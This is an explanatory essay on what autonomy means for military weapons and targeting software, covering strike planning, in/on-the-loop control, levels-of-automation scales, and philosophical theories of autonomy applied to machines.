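# The meanings of autonomy and human cognition under automation in military decisions

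## How military decisions to use force are made, and where machines enter

Armed forces use two kinds of automation when choosing and attacking targets. Autonomous weapon systems, once a person activates them, can select and engage targets without further human action. Decision-support systems are software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a human. Researchers who study autonomy and human cognition in this setting examine what these machines do and how working with them changes what people notice, believe and decide.

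Both kinds of machine have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand. Developers now rely largely on machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from large numbers of examples. Armed forces hope to use the resulting systems in places far more cluttered than the airspace around a warship.

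### One strike, from detection to assessment

Targeting is the military term for selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on the subject, divides it into two forms. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in time to schedule an attack. Dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and need a quicker response. In both forms, the attack follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

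Most of the work on a planned strike, such as one on a military compound, happens before any aircraft takes off. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this work, drawing on military documents, exercises and conversations with over fifty practitioners. In a NATO campaign, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns that guidance into military objectives. Intelligence analysts study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, which can take months, and work out where the compound fits. Staff then vet the file by checking whether the intelligence is correct and whether the compound does what the analysts think it does. They also validate the target by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives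 and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire).

The legal adviser, the chief targeteer and the director of operations brief the commander at a coordination board. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it for lack of intelligence. Specialists called weaponeers calculate the type and number of munitions needed to produce the desired effect. Targeting staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended harm to civilians and their property. The commander then assigns the target to the air component. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

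*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, follows the pilot through the rest of the strike. The pilot, in an F-16, receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended bombs, the damage estimate and a forecast of heavy cloud and rain. To find the target, the pilot flies towards preprogrammed coordinates. Fixing it would normally mean turning sensors on it to confirm its identity, but in this weather the pilot typically sees nothing and relies on the staff's earlier validation and the aircraft's systems. Tracking a building takes no effort. In the step confusingly also called "target", someone checks the law, the restrictions and the risks, and decides to attack. Here the staff have already done that, and because the damage estimate is low, the pilot may need no further permission from tactical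 command.

To engage, the pilot flies into the zone from which the bomb can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the release switch. The bomb then steers itself using satellite signals. Until other aircraft or people on the ground can collect more information, assessment is often limited to confirming that the bomb hit something. The pilot has not gathered intelligence on the compound or analyzed whether the attack is legal.

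In a dynamic strike, staffs have less time and may know the target in less detail, and the pilot can have a much larger part in keeping the attack lawful. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time for this process, so Ekelhof's account excludes self-defence.

The law that all these people must satisfy is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern every attack:

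- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive against the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must take feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

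### Where software acts

Software is now used in every stage of target selection, from discovery to execution, though Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process. Much of this use is at the start, where analysts have more data than they can read. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media (a process called sensor fusion), and its models then identify vehicles and structures. This description is based on Palantir's own marketing. According to Wood and colleagues, journalists tend to repeat that marketing without much scrutiny. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies similar image recognition to aerial video and satellite pictures.

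Other programs propose targets. Press reports describe Israel's Habsora, or Gospel, as a system that suggests buildings and other structures to attack, in part by checking whether a suspect telephone number is at a particular address. A companion system, Lavender, they say, ranks individual people. Sari thinks that checking a source's credibility is harder to hand over to a machine, because it depends on qualitative judgements that are hard to reduce to a formula.

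Software was already involved in choosing weapons before the current interest in AI. In 2018, Ekelhof described a standard program for estimating the effectiveness of most non-nuclear weapons and another, DCiDE, for estimating collateral damage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives a more recent example, an American start-up advertising a chatbot that helps to choose a munition. Software can also help to assess the damage after a strike.

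Machines are also used for terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon in the last part of its flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot, and one of them, TAF Drones, advertises a version that works on moving targets. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside whatever it hits. The comparison with film is a weak guide because, as Wood and colleagues allow, the developers probably chose their stills with care, and varied stills carry far more information than successive frames of a film. Reliability is still a concern,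 because the number of training images doesn't show how the missile performs in smoke or against a camouflaged vehicle.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

The drone module is an example of an autonomous weapon system, while the target list is an example of decision support. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two partly by timing: an autonomous weapon system acts only during a mission, whereas decision support can be used at any stage from planning to assessment. They also consider how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it.

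Autonomous weapons and decision support also leave people with different decisions. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance to attack a general kind of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the machine finds the particular vehicle. With decision support, a person still accepts or refuses a particular target. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

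The same equipment can fall on both sides of this distinction. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system has to be classified by its use, not its hardware. Sari keeps to a firmer test, based on whether the system itself delivers physical force. Under that test, decision support always requires at least one further human decision before force is used, though Sari adds that this decision may be reduced to a confirmation.

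Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* gives an invented example of how that could happen. Software merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and a damage estimate. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. After learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only aircraft already on station. The new option involves a bomb with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a legal officer must weigh the target's possible escape against the added danger to civilians. People make every formal decision in this example, but software has already determined which targets they compare and supplied the figures they use. An invented case cannot show how often commanders rely on such figures, but it does show why a rule that covers only weapons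 would not address the problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, as having this gap.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human's role with a metaphor from control engineering, in which the loop is the decision-making process. A review for NASA was already sorting control systems into those with and without "a human in the loop" in 1965. For weapons, *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes its definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A person is in the loop if the weapon delivers force only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon acts by itself while an operator supervises it and can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon acts with no human input or interaction.

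DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using these labels to judge AI, although they do distinguish machines that wait for a person from those that don't. One complaint is that the label depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only controlling speed and distance. The same problem arises with the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot would direct the drones like a coach calling plays, which might put the pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

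DiNapoli's other, more important complaint is that the labels set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot is in the loop by the ordinary test, because no bomb falls until the pilot presses the switch. But the pilot cannot see the compound and has little basis for refusing. The campaign group Article 36 maintains that pressing a fire button when a computer prompts it, without awareness of what is going on, is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof replies that a properly briefed pilot expects a particular effect on a known target, and that analysts, lawyers and a commander exercised their judgement earlier. That is a fair defence of this strike, but only because those people did examine the compound. The phrase "in the loop" would apply equally to a pilot whose coordinates came from a list that nobody had checked.

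Being on the loop guarantees no more, because the power to override is useful only if the operator notices the error in time, and commanders hope to save that time. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, urged the Senate to accept humans on the loop because of the need to act at "the speed of relevance".

Arguments about automated weapons often shift between two problems. The first is that "autonomy" has several senses. It can mean that a machine works for a while without outside control, that an agent governs itself by its own reasons, or that a weapon picks its own targets, and a statement that is true in one sense may be false in another. Even specialists blur the terms. Ekelhof sets aside the dispute over terms and calls automated, learning and autonomous software all "autonomous", and DiNapoli uses "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" more or less interchangeably.

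A human's presence does not guarantee human judgement. An officer with full authority to refuse may still approve bad advice. The officer may also reject good advice, an error that Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin consider potentially just as harmful in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). A 2016 volume edited by Nehal Bhuta and others, *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, addresses what autonomy means and how automation affects human thinking in a single part, "Meanings of autonomy and human cognition under automation". The two questions are hard to answer separately, because what an operator needs to know depends on which functions the machine has taken over.

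## What engineers mean by autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" both for what a machine can do without help and for how much people let it do without human approval. They have devised several scales and models to describe one or the other, and the Pentagon's advisers have urged it to stop using the best-known kind.

### Automation and autonomy

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, separates autonomy from automation in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for *Technology and Society*. An automated system applies clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data. An autonomous system interprets data about an unstructured world, generates alternatives and chooses between them under uncertainty. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) similarly distinguishes autonomous systems by their ability to formulate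 several courses of action and select one. Many machines fall in between. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, is highly automated in Cummings's terms. It uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses the link to its operators and lands itself at an emergency airfield.

This distinction between automation and autonomy differs from the one that defines an autonomous weapon system. Cummings classes the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as mainly automated, yet a Patriot in auto-fire mode counts as an autonomous weapon system. Cummings calls the Tomahawk cruise missile a hybrid of automation and autonomy because it navigates by comparing the scene below with digitised maps, but it is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person has already chosen the building it will hit.

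Other engineers don't make this distinction. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the US Secretary of Defense, traces the engineering term to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulated the speed of a steam engine. The Board counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. A governor applies one fixed rule to one clear input, so Cummings would have to call it automated.

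*Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020), an article on the law of war, sets out three terms that some writers use. An automatic device responds mechanically to its sensors. An automated device can adapt, but only within predefined rules. An autonomous device understands a higher-level intent and chooses how to achieve it, so people can predict its overall activity but perhaps not its individual actions.

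### Ten levels

Most later scales of automation descend from the one in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were studying supervisory control, in which a human sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and can intervene. For example, an operator on a ship might guide a robot arm to a nut on the seabed, leave the computer to unscrew it, and take over again if the nut jams. People at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter that idea, according to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

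A level of automation is how much of a given task the machine does. In the version that became standard, the levels run as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
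| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts entirely by itself, disregarding the person |

Different groups of levels on the scale measure different things, although the scale appears to measure one quantity. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, 5 and 6 concern permission, and 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, later made a five-level version for weapons.

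### Four functions

A single scale also has to treat a task as one thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, software that merges satellite and radar feeds automates much of the work of acquiring information, and a drone module that steers the final dive automates the action.

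The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues tell them to look first at how a choice affects the people who work with the machine, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination tasks. They tell designers to consider only afterward how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

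A hypothetical air-defence battery with manual and automatic modes, like the Patriot's, shows what the split adds. The scores below are illustrative. The decision scores use the ten levels above, and the others run from 1 for fully manual to 10 for fully automatic.

| Function | What happens | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar searches the sky and follows each object | 9 | 9 |
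| Analysing it | A computer classifies each object by its speed, height and path | 8 | 8 |
| Selecting a decision | The operator approves the engagement, or the computer decides and reports | 5 | 7 |
| Acting | The launcher fires and the interceptor steers itself | 9 | 9 |

The average is 7.75 in manual mode, when the battery waits for a person, and only half a point higher, 8.25, in automatic mode, when it doesn't. A hypothetical battery whose crew does much of the spotting and identifying (6 and 6) while a computer chooses the targets and fires (10 and 9) would also average 7.75, even though no one approves its shots. Averaging is also questionable because the steps of the scale may not be equal.

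Scoring the battery only on its decisions would also mislead by overstating human control. A 5 suggests a fairly even partnership, and "manual" suggests even more human control, but the operator sees only what the radar found, with the computer's label. If the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, the operator would be approving fire on what the system has labeled a missile.

The decision score is debatable. A crew that can still stop the launch in automatic mode arguably has a veto, which would make the score a 6. Level 6 applies whether the crew has thirty seconds to veto the launch or two. Cummings says that even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to act after seeing a problem, and gives this lag as the reason armed forces let defensive systems launch by themselves.

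### Independence, skill and design

The four functions describe how people and machines divide the work, but not how well the machine does its part or how it is built. In their chapter of the 2016 volume edited by Bhuta and others, Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini distinguish three aspects of technological autonomy. Independence is the extent to which a device can carry out its task without outside help. Cognitive skills are what it can perceive, work out and decide. Cognitive architecture is how its internal processes fit together, including whether it can adapt and whether it represents goals.

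A device can have a lot of one and very little of another. Kalpouzos, drawing on their analysis, gives the example of a landmine, which cannot move and has almost no cognitive capacity but needs nobody's approval to explode. Target-list software is nearly the opposite. It can sift more intercepted messages than a room of analysts, but it cannot attack a target by itself.

Sartor and Omicini hold that an autonomous system's architecture must let it modify itself so that its behaviour better fits its purposes in its environment. They give special attention to the belief-desire-intention design, in which "beliefs" are a stored model of the relevant facts, "desires" are goals, and "intentions" are the plans the system commits to. A supply drone built this way might have the goal of reaching a field hospital, detect that the wind has risen, and commit to a longer route through a valley.

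Sartor and Omicini argue that only goal-directed systems can be fully guided by norms, because a norm can play a part in their deliberation. When the supply drone compares routes, it could take into account a rule against crossing a village. A simpler drone with a forbidden zone marked on its map would avoid the village too, but it would not use the rule to choose a route. A commander who only needs the drone to stay away may well prefer the marked zone, which is easier to test. The difference matters more for rules that nobody can draw on a map, such as proportionality.

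In 2004, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun described a more practical measure of autonomy. As Kalpouzos quotes him, engineers often relate how much the environment can vary to the mean time between failures, the average time a machine works before something goes wrong. Suppose two robots each fail once in a hundred hours. If one works in a factory cell where every part arrives in the same place, and the other moves among crowds in a museum, the museum robot is more autonomous by this measure. Thrun's description contains no formula, and engineers have no agreed unit for the variety of an environment.

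A weapon's record depends on what counts as a failure. A landmine that detonates under every heavy footstep, in any weather, has an excellent record if the only failure is not exploding, but if exploding under a civilian also counts, its record is terrible wherever civilians walk.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This distinction is the best way to sort these measures. Thrun's measure concerns self-sufficiency, while the ten levels mostly concern self-directedness. When the crew of the air-defence battery switches it from manual to automatic, they make it more self-directed but no more self-sufficient, because its radar and classifier have not changed.

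Giving a machine too little or too much freedom for its abilities causes trouble. NASA did not fully trust the early Mars rovers to act by themselves, because a failure would have cost so much, and had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, or giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Even when freedom and abilities match, problems arise if operators can't see what the machine is doing or predict what it will do next. Bradshaw's co-author David Woods coined the phrase "strong silent automation" for this fault.

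### The dispute over levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", found them of little help to designers and recommended abandoning the idea. Its main complaint was that the armed services had misread Sheridan's scale, which provided a vocabulary for how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. They took it to mean that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission and that progress means reaching higher levels. But a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently from minute to minute. A drone may follow its route by itself while one person aims its camera and another decides whether anything in the picture matters.

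The Board blamed this habit for designs that worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff in any others. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by drones. But the Board attributed that number to demand exceeding what the design allowed for, with 85 drone orbits flown around the clock instead of the expected 20, so it is poor evidence against levels.

In their place, the Board proposed a framework with three views of a design. Designers would ask who uses each automated function, whether a vehicle's operator, a team leader or a mission commander. They would also ask how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission, and what the wider system gives up for each gain. For instance, software that finds the best plan for familiar conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones.

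The Pentagon had asked the task force to look for ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and one of the Board's objections to levels of autonomy is that they feed fears of uncontrolled machines. Readers who think some of those fears are justified won't see this as a fault in the levels. The Board also describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to broad delegation, which is hard to distinguish from the old scale without its separate levels.

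Bradshaw and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels have a consistent order. It is unclear, for example, whether a computer that picks a target and waits for approval is more autonomous than one that works out its own route to a target named by a person and then attacks it. They also object that the scale treats different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as interchangeable, and that it covers the division of tasks but not teamwork. The US Navy founded one of its programmes partly on the belief that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues think this belief overlooks how much of a crew's work is coordinating with others.

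Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, apply the argument to buying equipment. Buyers expect automation to reduce staff, training and errors, but operators get the additional job of monitoring the machine. People who monitor a machine tend to lose track of the situation.

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers one common criticism by saying that he and Verplank never intended the levels as guidance for design, and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but not of the roadmaps people built on it.

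Levels are easier to justify as a research tool, because an experimenter can vary how much the machine does and measure what changes. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator and had to track, monitor and attack. They always tracked and monitored manually. For the attack, they either did everything themselves, let the computer find and identify the target while they kept control of weapon release, or left the whole job to the computer. Tracking error was significantly higher with manual targeting than with partial or full automation, and it also differed significantly between those two.

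Twelve is a small sample, but the result counts against the view that levels are meaningless, since the degree of automation made a measurable difference. It also supports the critics on another point, because the difference appeared in tracking, which was not automated. The automation had therefore done more than relieve the pilots of one task.

Engineers still use levels of autonomy. Frizell (2024) considers how to define them for a highly autonomous warship. *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, includes a chapter on choosing the level of autonomy, which argues that a high level is not necessarily desirable for many tasks. Industries have also written their own sets of levels, as the National Academies observe, so "level 4" in one industry may not mean the same in another. Researchers continue to debate the use of levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge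 the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a special journal issue about whether researchers' methods have fallen behind the machines.

The critics are right about roadmaps and about rating a whole vehicle with a single number. Their case against the four-function model is weaker, since it appeared twelve years before the Board's report and already lets one system operate at several levels at once. But neither a single number nor the four-function model indicates whether the machine shows its operators enough information for them to work with it.

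### Learned systems and language models

The older schemes assume that an engineer can tell which function software performs and which rules it follows. Machine learning weakens both assumptions. A trained image classifier resembles automation because it usually applies the same fixed computation to every picture, but it also resembles autonomy because nobody wrote the rule and the pictures can be ambiguous.

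In 2019 Cummings judged such software far too unreliable to identify targets in changing scenes, citing a classifier that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. Developers have since put guidance software based on machine learning into drones and anti-tank missiles. Over-trust is now a risk with weapons that armies can buy. The level of automation doesn't indicate this risk, because two missiles at the same level can differ greatly in how often they misidentify a bus.

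Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, make the four functions harder to separate. When a planner asks one for strike options, it may select the relevant reports, draw inferences from them and rank the options in a single pass. An engineer can't easily reduce the automation of one function without affecting the others. Staff can break the job into separate requests and check each answer, but they will save less time than they hoped.

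The level also changes with the request. A planner uses a munitions chatbot at level 2 when asking for every suitable weapon and at level 4 when asking for the best one. The same model, unchanged, can operate at level 5 or above if a developer connects it to software that can send orders. A buyer therefore learns little from a level printed in a brochure. The scale works better as Sheridan originally used it, to describe one interaction at one moment.

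Kim, Anthis and Sebo note in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that robotics researchers rarely treat autonomy as more than the degree to which a robot works without human intervention. They suggest a broader view as robots become more sophisticated. Sartor and Omicini's account of architecture is broader, but language models fit it awkwardly too. A language-model agent, which pursues a goal through many steps and uses other software, can write out a plan much as a belief-desire-intention system forms one. But its facts, goals and commitments are not separate components that an engineer can inspect, and the written plan may not match the computation behind its actions. An operator can put a rule of engagement into the agent's instructions without being able to check how the rule affects its choices.

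Thrun's measure has the advantage of not depending on how a machine works inside, but someone has to count the failures. It's easy to see that a robot has failed when it drives into a wall, but a fluent summary that omits the school beside a target looks just like a good summary, and staff may discover the omission only after the strike, or never. The range of conditions is also hard to define, because it includes every way a planner might phrase a question. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the count has to start again.

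## What philosophers mean by autonomy

In philosophy, autonomy means self-government. The ancient Greeks used the word for self-governing city-states and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, hardly ever applied it to people. Philosophers now use it mainly for individuals. People govern themselves when their motives are in some sense their own, rather than imposed by other people or an addiction.

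The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are one's own. A drone that keeps flying after losing its radio link is unconstrained, so engineers who call it autonomous are describing something closer to freedom.

Authority over one's actions is also different from power over them. The same encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the example of a president whose army dictates which laws to approve. The president formally approves the laws, but the army governs. Brainwashed people and addicts are the usual examples of people whose motives control them as the army controls the president. Philosophers mostly agree about these cases but disagree about what has gone wrong in them, and their explanations imply different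 tests for a machine.

### Giving oneself the moral law

Immanuel Kant argues that people who weigh reasons before acting have to regard themselves as free, which means that nothing outside their will determines what they choose. A free will still needs a law to guide it. If that law came from a ruler or an appetite, something outside the will would determine its choices, so the will must give the law to itself. Because this law cannot depend on anyone's particular wants or circumstances, it has to hold for everyone. Kant concludes that people must act only on maxims (personal policies) that they could consistently will as universal laws.

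An autonomous weapon follows rules that its developers and commanders chose. A developer could add a module that tests whether everyone could adopt the policy behind each attack, but the machine would apply Kant's test only because someone had installed it. People also learn their first rules from others, but a Kantian would reply that they can ask whether a rule deserves obedience and drop it if it doesn't. To be autonomous in Kant's sense, a machine would have to question its rules of engagement in the same way and drop any it rejected, and few commanders would want a machine that did this.

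The fact that a machine is a physical mechanism doesn't settle whether it can be autonomous. Christine Korsgaard and other followers of Kant argue that people still have to work out what they have reason to do, even if earlier causes determine what they will decide. On that view, causal determination alone can't disqualify a machine. Incompatibilists believe that nobody governs an action that earlier events have fixed, so they would rule the machine out. But they would also have to rule out every human being if the world turned out to be deterministic.

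### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's theory of autonomy does not depend on the moral law. People have first-order desires, such as a craving for a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires, such as a wish to be rid of the craving. For Frankfurt, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire that is moving them. Addicts who act on a craving they hate are therefore not acting autonomously, while addicts who wholeheartedly want to be moved by their craving are, even if they could not resist it.

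Gerald Dworkin also makes reflection on one's desires central, but he treats autonomy as a feature of a person more than of single acts. He adds a condition of independence, which requires that other people have not manipulated the reflection.

Critics object that endorsement leads to a regress. If a desire becomes someone's own only when a higher desire endorses it, the higher desire seems to need endorsement too. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance towards the motive. But brainwashing could presumably produce satisfaction too.

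To be autonomous in this sense, a machine would need desires, attitudes towards those desires, and some way for the attitudes to control what it does. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed something that resembles the last of these. In his design for a military robot, a number he calls guilt rises each time a human reports a perceived ethical violation. When the number passes a set threshold, the robot stops firing. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) compares this to a thermostat that cuts off the heat. The comparison is fair because the number restrains the robot without giving it any view about whether it should be restrained.

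A language model appears to come closer to endorsing its goals, since it can write that it stands by them. That is weak evidence of endorsement, because a model trained on human writing could produce such a sentence without having any attitude towards its goals.

Frankfurt's theory doesn't require higher-order attitudes to come from any particular source, so a machine would not fail to be autonomous merely because someone built it for a purpose. Dworkin's independence condition is harder for a machine to meet, because the developers who choose its goals usually also train the standards it would use to review them.

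### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf, among others, hold that people govern themselves only if their motives, or the thinking that produces those motives, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against an action. Alfred Mele and John Christman instead require that people be able to evaluate and revise their motives by reasoning from what they already believe and want, even if those beliefs are badly wrong.

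Machines can approach these standards more easily, because an engineer can change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and attacks the radar if it isn't friendly. Sharkey and Suchman point out that it doesn't check whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or a hospital roof. An agent built on a language model might call off the attack if it learned that the radar was on a hospital or that its crew had surrendered. It would then be responding to a wider range of reasons, but philosophers have not agreed how wide the range must be. Good test results may also depend more on familiar wording than on any grasp of the reasons.

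Responsiveness to reasons may be too demanding a condition for autonomy, even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy gives the example of Othello, who is too jealous to see the many reasons for thinking Desdemona faithful, and kills her. He is still the author of the killing and accountable for it, so the entry argues that people can govern themselves while misunderstanding what they are doing.

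### Relations with other people

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy in opposition to theories that presuppose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls "atomistic conceptions of the self". On these accounts, people need self-respect and trust in their own judgement to govern themselves, and others can prevent them from developing either. According to Pisani's *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*, Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund treat justifying one's choices in response to criticism as central to autonomy.

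Marina Oshana and others also hold that autonomy requires freedom from severe constraint by other people, even constraint a person has accepted voluntarily. Taken strictly, this might mean that a volunteer soldier under orders is not autonomous. Critics object that theorists who add such conditions end up reserving autonomy for the ways of life they approve of.

To qualify as autonomous, a machine would have to take part in the exchange of criticism and justification. Printing an explanation on request would not be enough. The machine would have to be committed to its answer, change its mind when the criticism was good, and have something like trust in its own judgement. A weapon is also more completely under others' command than any soldier, since its owners can copy it, rewrite it or switch it off. Anyone who thinks autonomy requires freedom from such control would therefore not consider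 a weapon autonomous.

### Weber and Suchman's argument

Relational philosophers still attribute autonomy to individual people. Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman, who study technology as a social practice, disagree. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter of the volume edited by Bhuta and others, they argue that autonomy belongs to particular arrangements of people and machines, not to either alone.

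Their argument begins with the history of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener tried to build a device that would predict an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft guns. The project failed, but as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, it led him to think of purpose as feedback, in which a system acts to narrow the gap between the present state and the intended one, such as the distance between a bursting shell and its target. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow applied this analysis to machines, animals and people. Four years later, Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a set of four connected electrical units that resisted disturbances. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the Homeostat's model of goal-directed search became central to AI.

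Weber and Suchman trace these ideas into behaviour-based robotics, in which a robot has no detailed central plan and its behaviour emerges from many simple reactions to its surroundings. They argue that both fields challenged the Enlightenment picture of the self-contained, rational individual by explaining action through the interplay of a system and its environment. But when researchers designed "autonomous" machines, they brought back parts of that picture, with the robot as the individual.

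Weber and Suchman find this picture in the Pentagon's 2013–2038 roadmap for unmanned systems, which describes an advance from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous systems that can make decisions without human interaction.

As an alternative, Weber and Suchman draw on feminist studies of technology and treat autonomy as an effect of how people build, use and describe machines. The bomb in the F-16 strike, for example, could steer itself only because analysts had chosen an aim point, satellites supplied its position and a ground crew had loaded it. Calling either the bomb or the pilot autonomous credits one component with the work of the whole arrangement. Their political conclusion is that if people's practices produce automated weapons, the weapons are not an inevitable advance and people can intervene.

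The argument works well against the roadmap, which presents autonomy as something a machine acquires by itself. It is less helpful for comparing arrangements. Weber and Suchman could call an air-defence battery's manual and automatic modes different configurations, but they would need something like the engineers' vocabulary to explain how the modes differ.

A more serious objection is that their view makes it harder to establish who decided. After an unlawful strike, the commander can point to the analyst, the analyst to the software and the developer to the data, and each can truthfully say that they did not act alone. In a later article, *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber acknowledge that the question of how to attribute accountability in such arrangements remains unanswered.

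Weber and Suchman reply by separating explanation from accountability. They think investigators should study people and machines together to explain how an attack came about. But political, legal and moral institutions have to mark out the human part to hold someone to account, and Weber and Suchman want them to do so. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) treats the objection as a reason to act, arguing that people urgently need to put human deliberation back at the centre of life-and-death matters because human capacities to act are increasingly inseparable from technology.

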